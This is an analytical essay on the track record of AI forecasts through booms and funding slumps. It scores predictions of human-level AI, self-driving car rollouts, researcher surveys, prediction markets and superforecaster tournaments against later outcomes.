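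Patrick Winston, the head of MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. One man's recollection is weak evidence, but it suggests that researchers can also make bold promises when money is scarce.

### Did the quiet years produce undershoot?

Two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the New York Times quoted Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, as saying it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat people at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Measured against 2097, Hut's error is −81 years, far larger than Simon's error about chess and the largest underestimate of AI progress in the period. But Hut did not work on AI and said only that it "may" take that long.

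The people who forecast human-level AI in these years were much bolder. Muehlhauser reports that a search for published individual forecasts found only three between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. Both men estimated the computing power of the human brain and worked out when computers would match it if the hardware trend continued, so their forecasts had little to do with expert systems.

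In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec estimated that human-level intelligence would require 10 trillion operations a second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Virginia Tech built a machine that fast for about $5 million in 2003, so he was right about the hardware and perhaps too cautious, but nobody knew how to make the machine think. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) point out in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* that forecasts based on hardware hold only if AI needs no new insights, which few of the forecasters had tried to show. Moravec did allow more time for the intelligence itself, expecting robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, by 2038.

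In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many forecasts with specific dates, some about narrower abilities. In 1990 he expected a computer to be chess champion by 2000. In 1999 he expected that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating it to a computer, and that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person in conversation. In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet against Kurzweil's Turing test prediction.

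| Forecast | Made | Due | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, brain-scale computer for $10 million | 1988 | before 2010 | 0 to −7 |
| Kurzweil, chess champion | 1990 | by 2000 | 0 to −3 |
| Vinge, superhuman intelligence | 1993 | by 2023 | +3 so far |
| Hut, Go | 1997 | about 2097 | −81 |
| Kurzweil, most text dictated | 1999 | by 2009 | +17 so far |
| Kurzweil, Turing test | 1999 | by 2029 | Not yet due |

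Moravec and Kurzweil predicted what would happen by a certain date, so an early arrival doesn't show they were wrong. Vinge was wrong only on a strict reading, since some people would say the means he predicted already exist. Hut's remark is the only clear underestimate of progress in the table.

Forecasters who extrapolated hardware trends had little reason to become pessimistic when AI lost its funding, because computers kept getting cheaper throughout the slump. Other researchers may well have been pessimistic, but most published no predicted dates.

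### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

Researchers have tried to make up for the shortage by pooling every forecast they could find. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. They found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

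Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters most often predicted AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, with 34 of the 95 predictions falling between 16 and 25 years. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012, most of them made before the slump of the 1980s and 1990s, had a similar spread. One explanation is that such a date is near enough to make the work seem important, but far enough off that nobody will check it during the forecaster's career. They found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

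AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the collection with 65 predictions. The editors removed survey results, duplicates, repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. They also added predictions the first search had missed.

In this version, the correlation between the year of a statement and the number of years its author expected to wait was 0.13, so the date of a forecast accounts for less than 2% of the variation in waits. Forecasts made before and after 2000 were also similar. The shares of the two groups expecting AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance. But most of the 65 forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so opinion had little time to change.

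The exceptions are six predictions from before 1980, which all predicted waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. This figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the early forecasters knew one another and may have shared their reasons.

### Who made the predictions

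AI Impacts also compared public statements with surveys of similar people. AI researchers who volunteered a forecast gave a median of 2051, while those whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 gave a median of 2062. Survey dates were also later than comparable statements by seven years at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI, or human-level AI) and by 23 years in a survey by the sociologist William Bainbridge. Three other surveys fell within the range of comparable statements, and one group of Kruel's interviewees gave a date two years earlier.

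AI Impacts concludes that public statements predict dates about a decade earlier than surveys do. The matching was rough, and Kruel's interviews count as both statements and survey answers. Still, this is the most direct evidence that people with short timelines are more likely to make public predictions. A ten-year gap between boom-time statements and winter surveys could therefore come from the type of source alone.

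Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and non-experts predict alike, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used the "expert authority" column, which recorded how someone had reached a prediction, so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert. Darrach, the Life magazine journalist, counted as an expert, and Moravec, Kurzweil and Good each appeared in both groups.

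After Grace reported the error, Armstrong sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field. Of the forecasts from people working directly on AGI, 54% put AGI 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. Among forecasts made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for the AGI group and 2051, 18 years later, for the other AI researchers. Dates about two decades away were still popular after the correction, but much less so among the other AI researchers.

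The collection also draws on a narrow social circle. Muehlhauser traced 18 of the 65 forecasts to a close-knit group of futurists who met through mailing lists in the 1990s, and another 23 to Kruel's interviews. Most of those interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created, and one of MIRI's founders belonged to the futurist group. Muehlhauser came across several forecasts that the collection lacked. He suspects that people from another network, such as machine-learning researchers, would have gathered a fairly different set.

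### Expectations without errors

A forecaster's expected wait for AI can be measured as soon as the forecast is made, so in principle the collection can show whether people expected AI sooner in booms. It provides a little evidence that they did in the 1960s, but almost no evidence either way for the expert-systems boom, which falls in a gap with only three forecasts. Comparing forecasts from before and after 2000 doesn't help much either, because the quiet years, by Haigh's dates, run from the late 1980s to about 2010, covering most of both periods.

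Errors are a different matter, because most of the forecasts are censored: the median date in the cleaned collection is 2037.

Even complete data could make funding appear to affect forecast errors when it doesn't. Suppose forecasters always expect human-level AI to be 25 years away, regardless of funding, and it arrives in 2035. A forecaster in the boom of 1965 would have predicted 1990 and been 45 years too early. A forecaster in the slump of 1995 would have predicted 2020 and been 15 years too early. The boom forecaster's error is three times as large only because the forecast came 30 years earlier.

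## Self-driving cars: forecasts through a boom and a slump

Self-driving cars went through a boom, a slump and a recovery in about ten years. Company heads, sceptics and forecasting crowds all gave dates for the technology's progress, and many of those dates have passed. These forecasts are therefore much easier to score than forecasts of human-level AI, for most of which the outcome is not yet known.

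Most of the forecasts concern Level 4 cars, which need nobody at the wheel within a set area and under set conditions. A robotaxi is a Level 4 taxi.

### The money, 2016 to 2026

Venture investors put more than $4 billion into self-driving technology in 2017, up from roughly $626 million in 2016, according to PitchBook figures in Cottonwood's *The most active VC investors in autonomous vehicle tech* (2018). Crunchbase figures on CryptoRank show a peak of $12.7 billion in 2021, then $5.9 billion in 2022 and $5.7 billion in 2023. In the first four months of 2024, start-ups raised less than $800 million, before a few large deals began the recovery. Using S&P Global data, Vidal and Gupta (2026) report $10.18 billion for 2025 and $23.26 billion for January to April 2026, including $16 billion raised by Alphabet's Waymo. The three data companies count different deals, so their totals are not comparable,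 but the rise, the fall and the recovery each appear within a single company's data.

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the self-driving company they had jointly funded, in October 2022. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recounts in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that General Motors suspended its Cruise robotaxis in late 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and disbanded the service in December 2024.

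People recognised this slump while it was happening. *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022) appeared in Fortune about a week before Argo closed. The slump was confined to one branch of AI, since OpenAI released ChatGPT a month later and investment in language models surged. Anyone forecasting robotaxis in 2023 was therefore doing so in a funding winter, even though chatbots were in a boom.

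### What the sellers promised

Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, written while investment was rising, describes a consensus that the technology would be ready for wide deployment "in a matter of years rather than decades". That forecast is too vague to score, but several company heads gave dates.

In 2013 Nissan promised to have several self-driving models on sale by 2020. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals for ride-hailing fleets by 2021. Lyft's president, John Zimmer, wrote the same year that driverless cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years, and that private car ownership would all but end in major US cities by 2025. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year.

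| Promise | Made | Due | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissan, self-driving models on sale | 2013 | 2020 | +6 so far |
| Ford, fleet car without pedals | 2016 | 2021 | +5 so far |
| Lyft, most rides driverless | 2016 | 2021 | +5 so far |
| Lyft, end of private car ownership in major US cities | 2016 | 2025 | +1 so far |
| Tesla, a million robotaxis | 2019 | 2020 | +6 so far |

The forecast about the end of private car ownership in major US cities has the smallest error in the table, even though it was the furthest from the truth. Private ownership has not come close to ending in any of those cities. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided only 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Ford's promise looks better as a forecast about the technology than as a plan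 for Ford itself. By 2025, about four years after Ford's date, Amazon's Zoox was carrying passengers in Las Vegas in cars with no driver controls.

Brooks keeps a longer list of twenty predictions that major executives made around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. Brooks does not count a car as driverless if remote staff sometimes help it, so a more lenient judge might classify a few predictions as late instead of unfulfilled.

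Nissan, Ford and Tesla missed target dates in 2020 and 2021, while investment was still rising to its peak, so lack of money cannot explain these earliest failures. The companies either misjudged the technology or promised more than they believed, and they had cars or shares to sell. Few dated forecasts from the boom came from people with nothing to sell, so it is hard to separate the effect of the boom from the effect of sales incentives.

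McKinsey's *What’s next for autonomous vehicles?* surveyed 75 industry executives in 2021, the peak year for investment. Their answers give some idea of what insiders thought when they were not addressing customers. The executives expected private cars that could drive themselves on highways by 2024 or 2025, and those at start-ups expected them sooner than those at established companies. Carmakers missed those dates too. *Companies are racing to make self-driving cars. But why?* reports that General Motors, Geely and Mobileye made similar promises in public in January 2022, saying that private buyers could have a self-driving car before 2030, and perhaps by 2024.

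Tesla's forecasts were still too optimistic after the slump. In October 2025 Musk said its Austin service would grow to 500 vehicles by the end of the year. By November he was talking of doubling the fleet, which Brooks calculates would mean 60 vehicles. Musk had also wanted to expand to six more cities by the end of the year, but Tesla was not operating in any of them by then. These forecasts looked only months ahead, so the optimism seems to owe more to Tesla itself than to the state of the market.

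### Regulators and accidents

Some of the delay had little to do with AI. In McKinsey's 2021 and 2023 surveys, about 60% of executives named regulation as the biggest obstacle. Accidents mattered too. Cruise, the first company with a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, never recovered from its crash and from not being fully open about its safety problems.

Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and returned to them at the end of July. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that its weekly rides in California fell about 9% below June's level in July and August, then rose roughly 24% in September. AI developers don't need a permit to improve a benchmark score, and a mistake on a benchmark doesn't injure anyone. The size of the forecast errors in this cycle is therefore a poor guide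 to the size of errors in AI forecasts generally, though their direction may still be informative.

### Rodney Brooks's dates

On 1 January 2018, early in the boom, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* contains the full list as of mid-2026.

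| Driverless taxis in the US | No earlier than | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limited hours | 2021 | By 2023, with remote help |
| Ten major cities | 2025 | 2026, with remote help |
| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 13 or 14 by September 2026 |
| One major city, with passengers choosing where to start and stop | 2032 | By the end of 2024, with remote help |
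| Every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet due |

Brooks did far better than the executives, but the comparison is not quite fair, because a late event breaks a promise to deliver "by" a date but can never contradict a "no earlier than" forecast. Someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside every milestone would have done well too. Brooks deserves more credit than that because some of his dates were close. Waymo passed ten cities one year after the earliest date he allowed, although he had also expected people to drive the same cars at other times, which did not happen.

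Brooks wrote that by the end of 2024 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that looked and felt like the one he had forecast for 2032, "8 years earlier than I predicted". Measured that way, his error is −8 years, a large undershoot made during a boom. He does not count the forecast as a mistake, because remote staff help the cars and the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

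The remote staff are important. When a power cut put out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, so many Waymos asked for human confirmation that the staff fell behind and stationary cars blocked junctions. But they seem to help less often than Brooks supposed. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed it happened every few miles. Waymo reported 161,824 remote-assistance stops to California's regulator for the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard calculates that this is 4.9 per thousand miles, or about one every 200 miles. That figure may leave out help that a car receives without stopping.

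Brooks also changed his standard in mid-2026, when he decided to count services with remote help towards his 50-city prediction. This made the prediction easier to prove wrong. He still expects to be right, since Waymo would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027. Under the same standard, the 2032 prediction would already have failed.

### Forecasts made in the slump

If funding winters make forecasters too pessimistic, as is commonly believed, forecasts from 2022 to 2024 should be too low. Some commentators did become very pessimistic. The day after Argo closed, Etherington wrote in *It's time to admit self-driving cars aren't going to happen* (2022) that self-driving cars would not be everywhere "in our lifetimes". Etherington had previously been very optimistic, so this looks like the predicted overreaction to bad news, but nobody can score the forecast for decades.

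The *Los Angeles Times* article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. That verdict was premature, as Waymo kept running and its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 150,000 in October 2024. The article also quoted Brooks's warning that another AI winter might come soon. The wider AI boom continued, though Brooks had described a winter only as a possibility.

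Crowd forecasts are easier to check. The table below covers six questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market where people bet with play money.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxi from Oakland to San Francisco by January 2024 | 1% | No |
| Cruise running driverless rides in January 2026 | 1% | No |
| US states with Waymo open to the public in January 2026 | 4.1 | 4 |
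| Metropolitan areas with Waymo at the end of 2025 | 51% on six or more | 6 to 7 |
| Weekly paid Waymo rides at the end of 2025 | 63% on 400,000 to 800,000 | More than 450,000 |
| Large metropolitan areas with Waymo at the end of 2026 | 42% on 9 to 16 | About 13 by September |

The two 1% forecasts are weak evidence. The 1% for Metaculus' *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take* (2022) is the final forecast, made when the answer was nearly certain. Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, will Cruise operate a rider-only ride-hailing service* (2024) opened only after Cruise had suspended its cars.

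The forecasts about Waymo are more useful. The 31 forecasters in Metaculus' *On January 1, 2026, in how many US states will Waymo's rider-only* (2024) were almost exactly right. Their median in October 2024 was 3.7 states, according to a related Metaculus page by the user lbiii. At the end of 2025, Waymo's five cities were in four states: California, Arizona, Texas and Georgia.

In about January 2025, just after the slump, bettors on Manifold's *How many cities will Waymo serve at the end of 2025?* put 51% on six or more, though the most popular answer was four or five. The outcome in Manifold's *How many US metro areas will Waymo serve* was six to seven, so the middle of their forecast was about right and the most popular answer was slightly low. The rules counted San Francisco and San Jose separately.

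Bettors in Manifold's *How many paid Waymo rides per week at the end of 2025?* correctly expected rapid growth. They gave 18% to fewer than 400,000 rides and 18% to 800,000 or more, so they favoured neither extreme. In September 2024, bettors in Manifold's *How many top-50 US metros will Waymo serve* gave a one-in-three chance to eight areas or fewer by the end of 2026, but the range they considered most likely now looks correct.

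*Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, while *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas. Some of the newest services initially admitted only people who had signed up, and Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced in October that anyone could ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa. In California alone, Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 357,000 a week.

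None of the six crowd forecasts clearly undershot, but the sample is small, and four of the six depend on the expansion of one company, Waymo. The forecasts also had horizons of no more than about two years, and most date from 2024 or later, when Waymo's growth was already visible. The slump in venture funding barely affected Waymo, which had a rich parent company and raised $5.6 billion for its 2025 expansion. A crowd could forecast well by reading Waymo's plans, regardless of how the rest of the industry was doing.

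### Forecasts that are not yet due

Analysts and executives made longer-range forecasts, some of which may still prove too low. Just Auto's *When will we have driverless vehicles?*, from June 2024, forecasts worldwide sales of only 250,000 cars at Level 4 or above in 2030. McKinsey repeated its survey in 2023, which gives the closest available comparison of how the same kinds of people answered the same question in a boom and in a slump.

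In 2021 the executives had expected robotaxis at scale in 2026 or later. In McKinsey's *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, the 2023 survey, they expected them by 2030. Across all types of self-driving vehicle, they had pushed their dates back by two to three years in two years, so the technology seemed no nearer than before. In McKinsey's *Where to next?*, the third survey, executives moved the date for a large-scale worldwide rollout back by only one year, from 2029 to 2030. They therefore pushed their dates back faster in the slump than in the recovery, which fits the common belief, but they may have been correcting their earlier optimism. McKinsey's wording also varied, and "large scale" isn't defined clearly enough to determine who was right.

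The World Economic Forum (2025) concluded that predictions about self-driving cars "have tended to be overly optimistic" and that large-scale use would take longer than most people had expected. Connected Automated Driving's *Autonomous Vehicles* forecasts that robotaxis will operate in large numbers in 40 to 80 cities worldwide by 2035.

The 2025 expert panel's forecast will be easier to score. Its median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027. The superforecaster Dan Mayland expected 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The share was 0.27% at the end of 2024, so it would have to triple every year to match the median expert's forecast and double every year to match Mayland's. Mayland thought that expanding city by city and satisfying each regulator would slow the rollout, however quickly AI improved.

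So far, growth seems to have fallen between the two. Waymo provided 150,000 rides a week in October 2024 and more than 450,000 a week across the US by the time of McKinsey's third survey. Herger's headline gives 4 million trips a month, with a question mark, which would be about 920,000 a week. If that is right, rides have grown roughly 2.6-fold a year since October 2024. Growth in California has been slower, with 50% more rides in September 2026 than a year earlier, so the experts' figure depends on Waymo's new cities and its competitors.

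## Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets since 2012

Since 2012, thousands of AI researchers and hundreds of skilled forecasters have answered questions about AI tied to specific dates, and the outcomes of many are now known. Nearly all of these forecasts were made during the present boom, so they can show whether forecasters overestimate progress in a boom, but not whether the same people would underestimate it in a winter.

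Nobody can score the earliest of these surveys yet. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence", the usual survey term for human-level AI. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by a date between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. Later surveys also asked about nearer milestones, which are easier to check.

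### The 2016 researcher survey and its sequel

In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a school essay and beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds. In 2023 Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened and counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and it did. AI missed only one deadline that they had given it a 90% chance of meeting, the one for Angry Birds.

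The scoring was partly subjective, as Alexander admits. Going by the dates in the essay, the researchers expected seven or eight milestones too early rather than six, depending on whether half a year counts as too early. Alexander also lists one milestone, building a 3D scene from a video, as achieved in 2021 when scoring this survey but as not yet achieved when scoring the next. Even with these corrections, the errors went in both directions.

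According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI improved more slowly than the researchers expected at games and robotics, and faster at language and programming. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021 or 2022, but in 2023 none could. They expected AI to write simple Python programs in 2026, but it did so in 2021.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and 738 respondents, and this time the forecasts were poor. By Alexander's count, nine milestones arrived earlier than the median forecast and none arrived later. For eight of the nine, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of such an early arrival. AI had already reached at least three of them before the survey, including winning at poker, which respondents expected in 2027. Those may have been trick questions, but ChatGPT reached five more milestones about three months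 after the survey closed, and respondents had expected those to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that the good result of 2016 was partly luck. Whatever the year, respondents may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible task. If they always say six years and the event comes in 2023, the 2016 respondents look very accurate and the 2022 respondents are five years too late. The actual answers were about halfway between this habit and a fixed date, since the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later in the six years between the surveys.

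Other signs suggest that the respondents had no firm opinions. In 2016, Grace asked some respondents for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes, and they said 2020. She asked others for the probability that AI could do this by 2026, and they also said 50%. In 2022, the order in which respondents expected AI to reach the milestones correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

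Researchers went from mixed errors to clearly underestimating progress within a single boom, so the funding phase cannot explain the change. If Alexander is right that forecasters choose waiting times out of habit, they will overestimate progress when it is slow and underestimate it when it speeds up, even if their mood stays the same.

### Metaculus, 2019 to 2023

The earliest evidence from Metaculus weakly suggests that forecasters overestimated AI progress. Prieto cites an analysis from July 2021 that covered 64 AI questions with known answers. Forty-one of them asked whether some development would happen by a certain date, usually within a few months. The forecasts implied that about 17 of these developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the forecasts were accurate and the questions were independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would be about 2.5%. But the questions were not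 independent, because one slow year for AI affects many of them at once.

Some of these overshoots had little to do with AI's abilities. On a few questions, either apparently nobody had tried to raise the score, or a team met the technical standard but did not make the journal submission that the question required. Of 16 questions about quantities, progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on the other eight.

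The same analysis illustrates censoring. Another 41 questions asked for the date of an event. Only seven of those events had happened, six of them earlier than forecast. Late events had not yet had time to happen, so the six early ones are weak evidence that forecasters underestimated progress.

Prieto's 2023 analysis of a later tournament found that forecasts undershot on benchmarks and overshot on computing power and papers. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were also slightly too high, but by no more than chance could explain. When the forecasters were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic, with the true value more likely to fall in the bottom tenth of their range than between there and the middle.

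These overshoots are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the chips that AI developers rely on. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field. The forecasters undershot on the benchmark questions, which came closer to measuring what AI could do.

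Metaculus users also forecast the tournament's questions worse than most questions on the site. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all the site's questions of the same format (higher scores are better). Prize money did not improve the forecasts, and forecasts made two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

### Steinhardt's contest, 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted benchmark scores for June 2022. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. When researchers introduced it in January 2021, the best model solved about 7%. The superforecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50%, so their forecast was about 37 points too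 low.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the forecasters expected scores to rise from 44% to 57%. The actual score was 68%, so the forecast was 11 points too low.

The superforecasters had some reason for caution on MATH. Its creators had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just larger models. Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the superforecasters did, and believed that most of his colleagues expected less than he did.

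Steinhardt did much better a year later, in mid-2022, when he gave probability distributions for both scores in July 2023. The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, according to Planned Obsolescence. One bad miss seems to have been enough to correct the forecasts of someone following the field closely.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on various global risks in 2022. The superforecasters badly underestimated the cost of training runs. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to what later happened.

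| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best high-school mathematicians, in July 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given the four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups' forecasts were too low, the superforecasters' by much more. However, all four outcomes depended on better language models, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

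The superforecasters overestimated progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture, which is evidence against their being pessimistic about technology in general. The climate experts overestimated it even more. They expected hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram, less than half the actual figure, and machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, 60 times the actual amount. As with AI, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters did, but here it made them less accurate.

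This comparison also makes it harder to attribute the errors to the boom. Green technology was attracting plenty of money and enthusiasm in 2022 too, yet forecasters overestimated it while underestimating AI. The errors probably had a more specific cause than general excitement.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions with known answers. A rule that extended the current trend was more accurate than individual forecasters, and the groups' median forecasts were not clearly better than the rule. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

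### Forecasts for the end of 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025), from the website AI Digest, reports a survey on what would happen in AI during 2025. The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 usable responses, mainly through social media and a newsletter. Half of the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030, far sooner than most researchers did, so if enthusiasts overshoot in a boom, this group should have overshot.

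Epoch AI published the results.

| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | +7 points |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | −13 points |
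| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | −1 point |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

Forecasters expected the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, to rise about 16 points from the 71.7% that OpenAI's model o3 scored in December 2024. It rose nine, so the overshoot of about seven points was large relative to the actual gain. The forecasters had argued that the tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies worked hard to raise this particular score, and that scores usually climb quickly past the halfway mark. Epoch AI's analyst thought these arguments were broadly right and could not fully explain why the score stopped near 80%. Flawed questions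 probably make up only 5 to 10% of the test, and various models had together solved 87% of it.

Respondents also overestimated public concern. They expected the share of Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem to grow more than fourfold, but it grew by less than half. Some had expected job losses and fears about AI safety to push the figure above 5%. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much others think about it. Many respondents probably also picked a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought.

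Respondents underestimated revenue the most. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many said they expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

On Cybench, some respondents expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Respondents made a similar mistake about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, and it did. Respondents had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. They gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise and a 65% chance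 that the model autonomy rating would. Both also rose.

The good result on FrontierMath depended on when people answered. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, o3 exceeded the median score that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025, a year early. Respondents who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts, so the pooled median of 40% combines forecasts that were badly wrong within weeks with forecasts that took o3 into account.

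Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 model of AI timelines allowed for growing budgets, came third in the survey. She reports in her scorecard on Planned Obsolescence that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also overestimated public concern, while her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low. She had believed people usually underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate AI's practical value, but she did the opposite.

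Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores for the coming year than those who gave later dates. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate overall, but the difference could be due to chance.

### The expert panel, 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also includes superforecasters and members of the public, began in the summer of 2025. Todd, who joined it that August, compared its forecasts with events up to October 2026.

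On FrontierMath, Todd predicted a score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel predicted. AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so Todd's forecast was already 62 points too low, and most of the panel's were further off. Newsletter readers who answered AI Digest's survey more than six months before the panel made its forecasts had expected a higher score for the end of 2025 than most of the experts expected for the end of 2026.

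On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd's forecast of 23% by the end of 2026 was again well above average. The best system reached 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd gives two reasons for these misses. First, AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so Todd forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd had thought in percentage points, although low scores tend to grow by multiplication. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in some period, the same rate of growth would take a score from 10% to 20% in that time, not from 10% to 12%.

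The panel's forecasts of task length were similarly cautious. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, members forecast METR's task length at 80% reliability for the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

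An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, the average pace from 2019 to 2025. The experts' year-end forecast therefore matched the long-run trend but missed the recent acceleration. They expected slower growth in later years. At a seven-month doubling time, 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 would become eight hours in the second half of 2027. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks to reach a 50% chance in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

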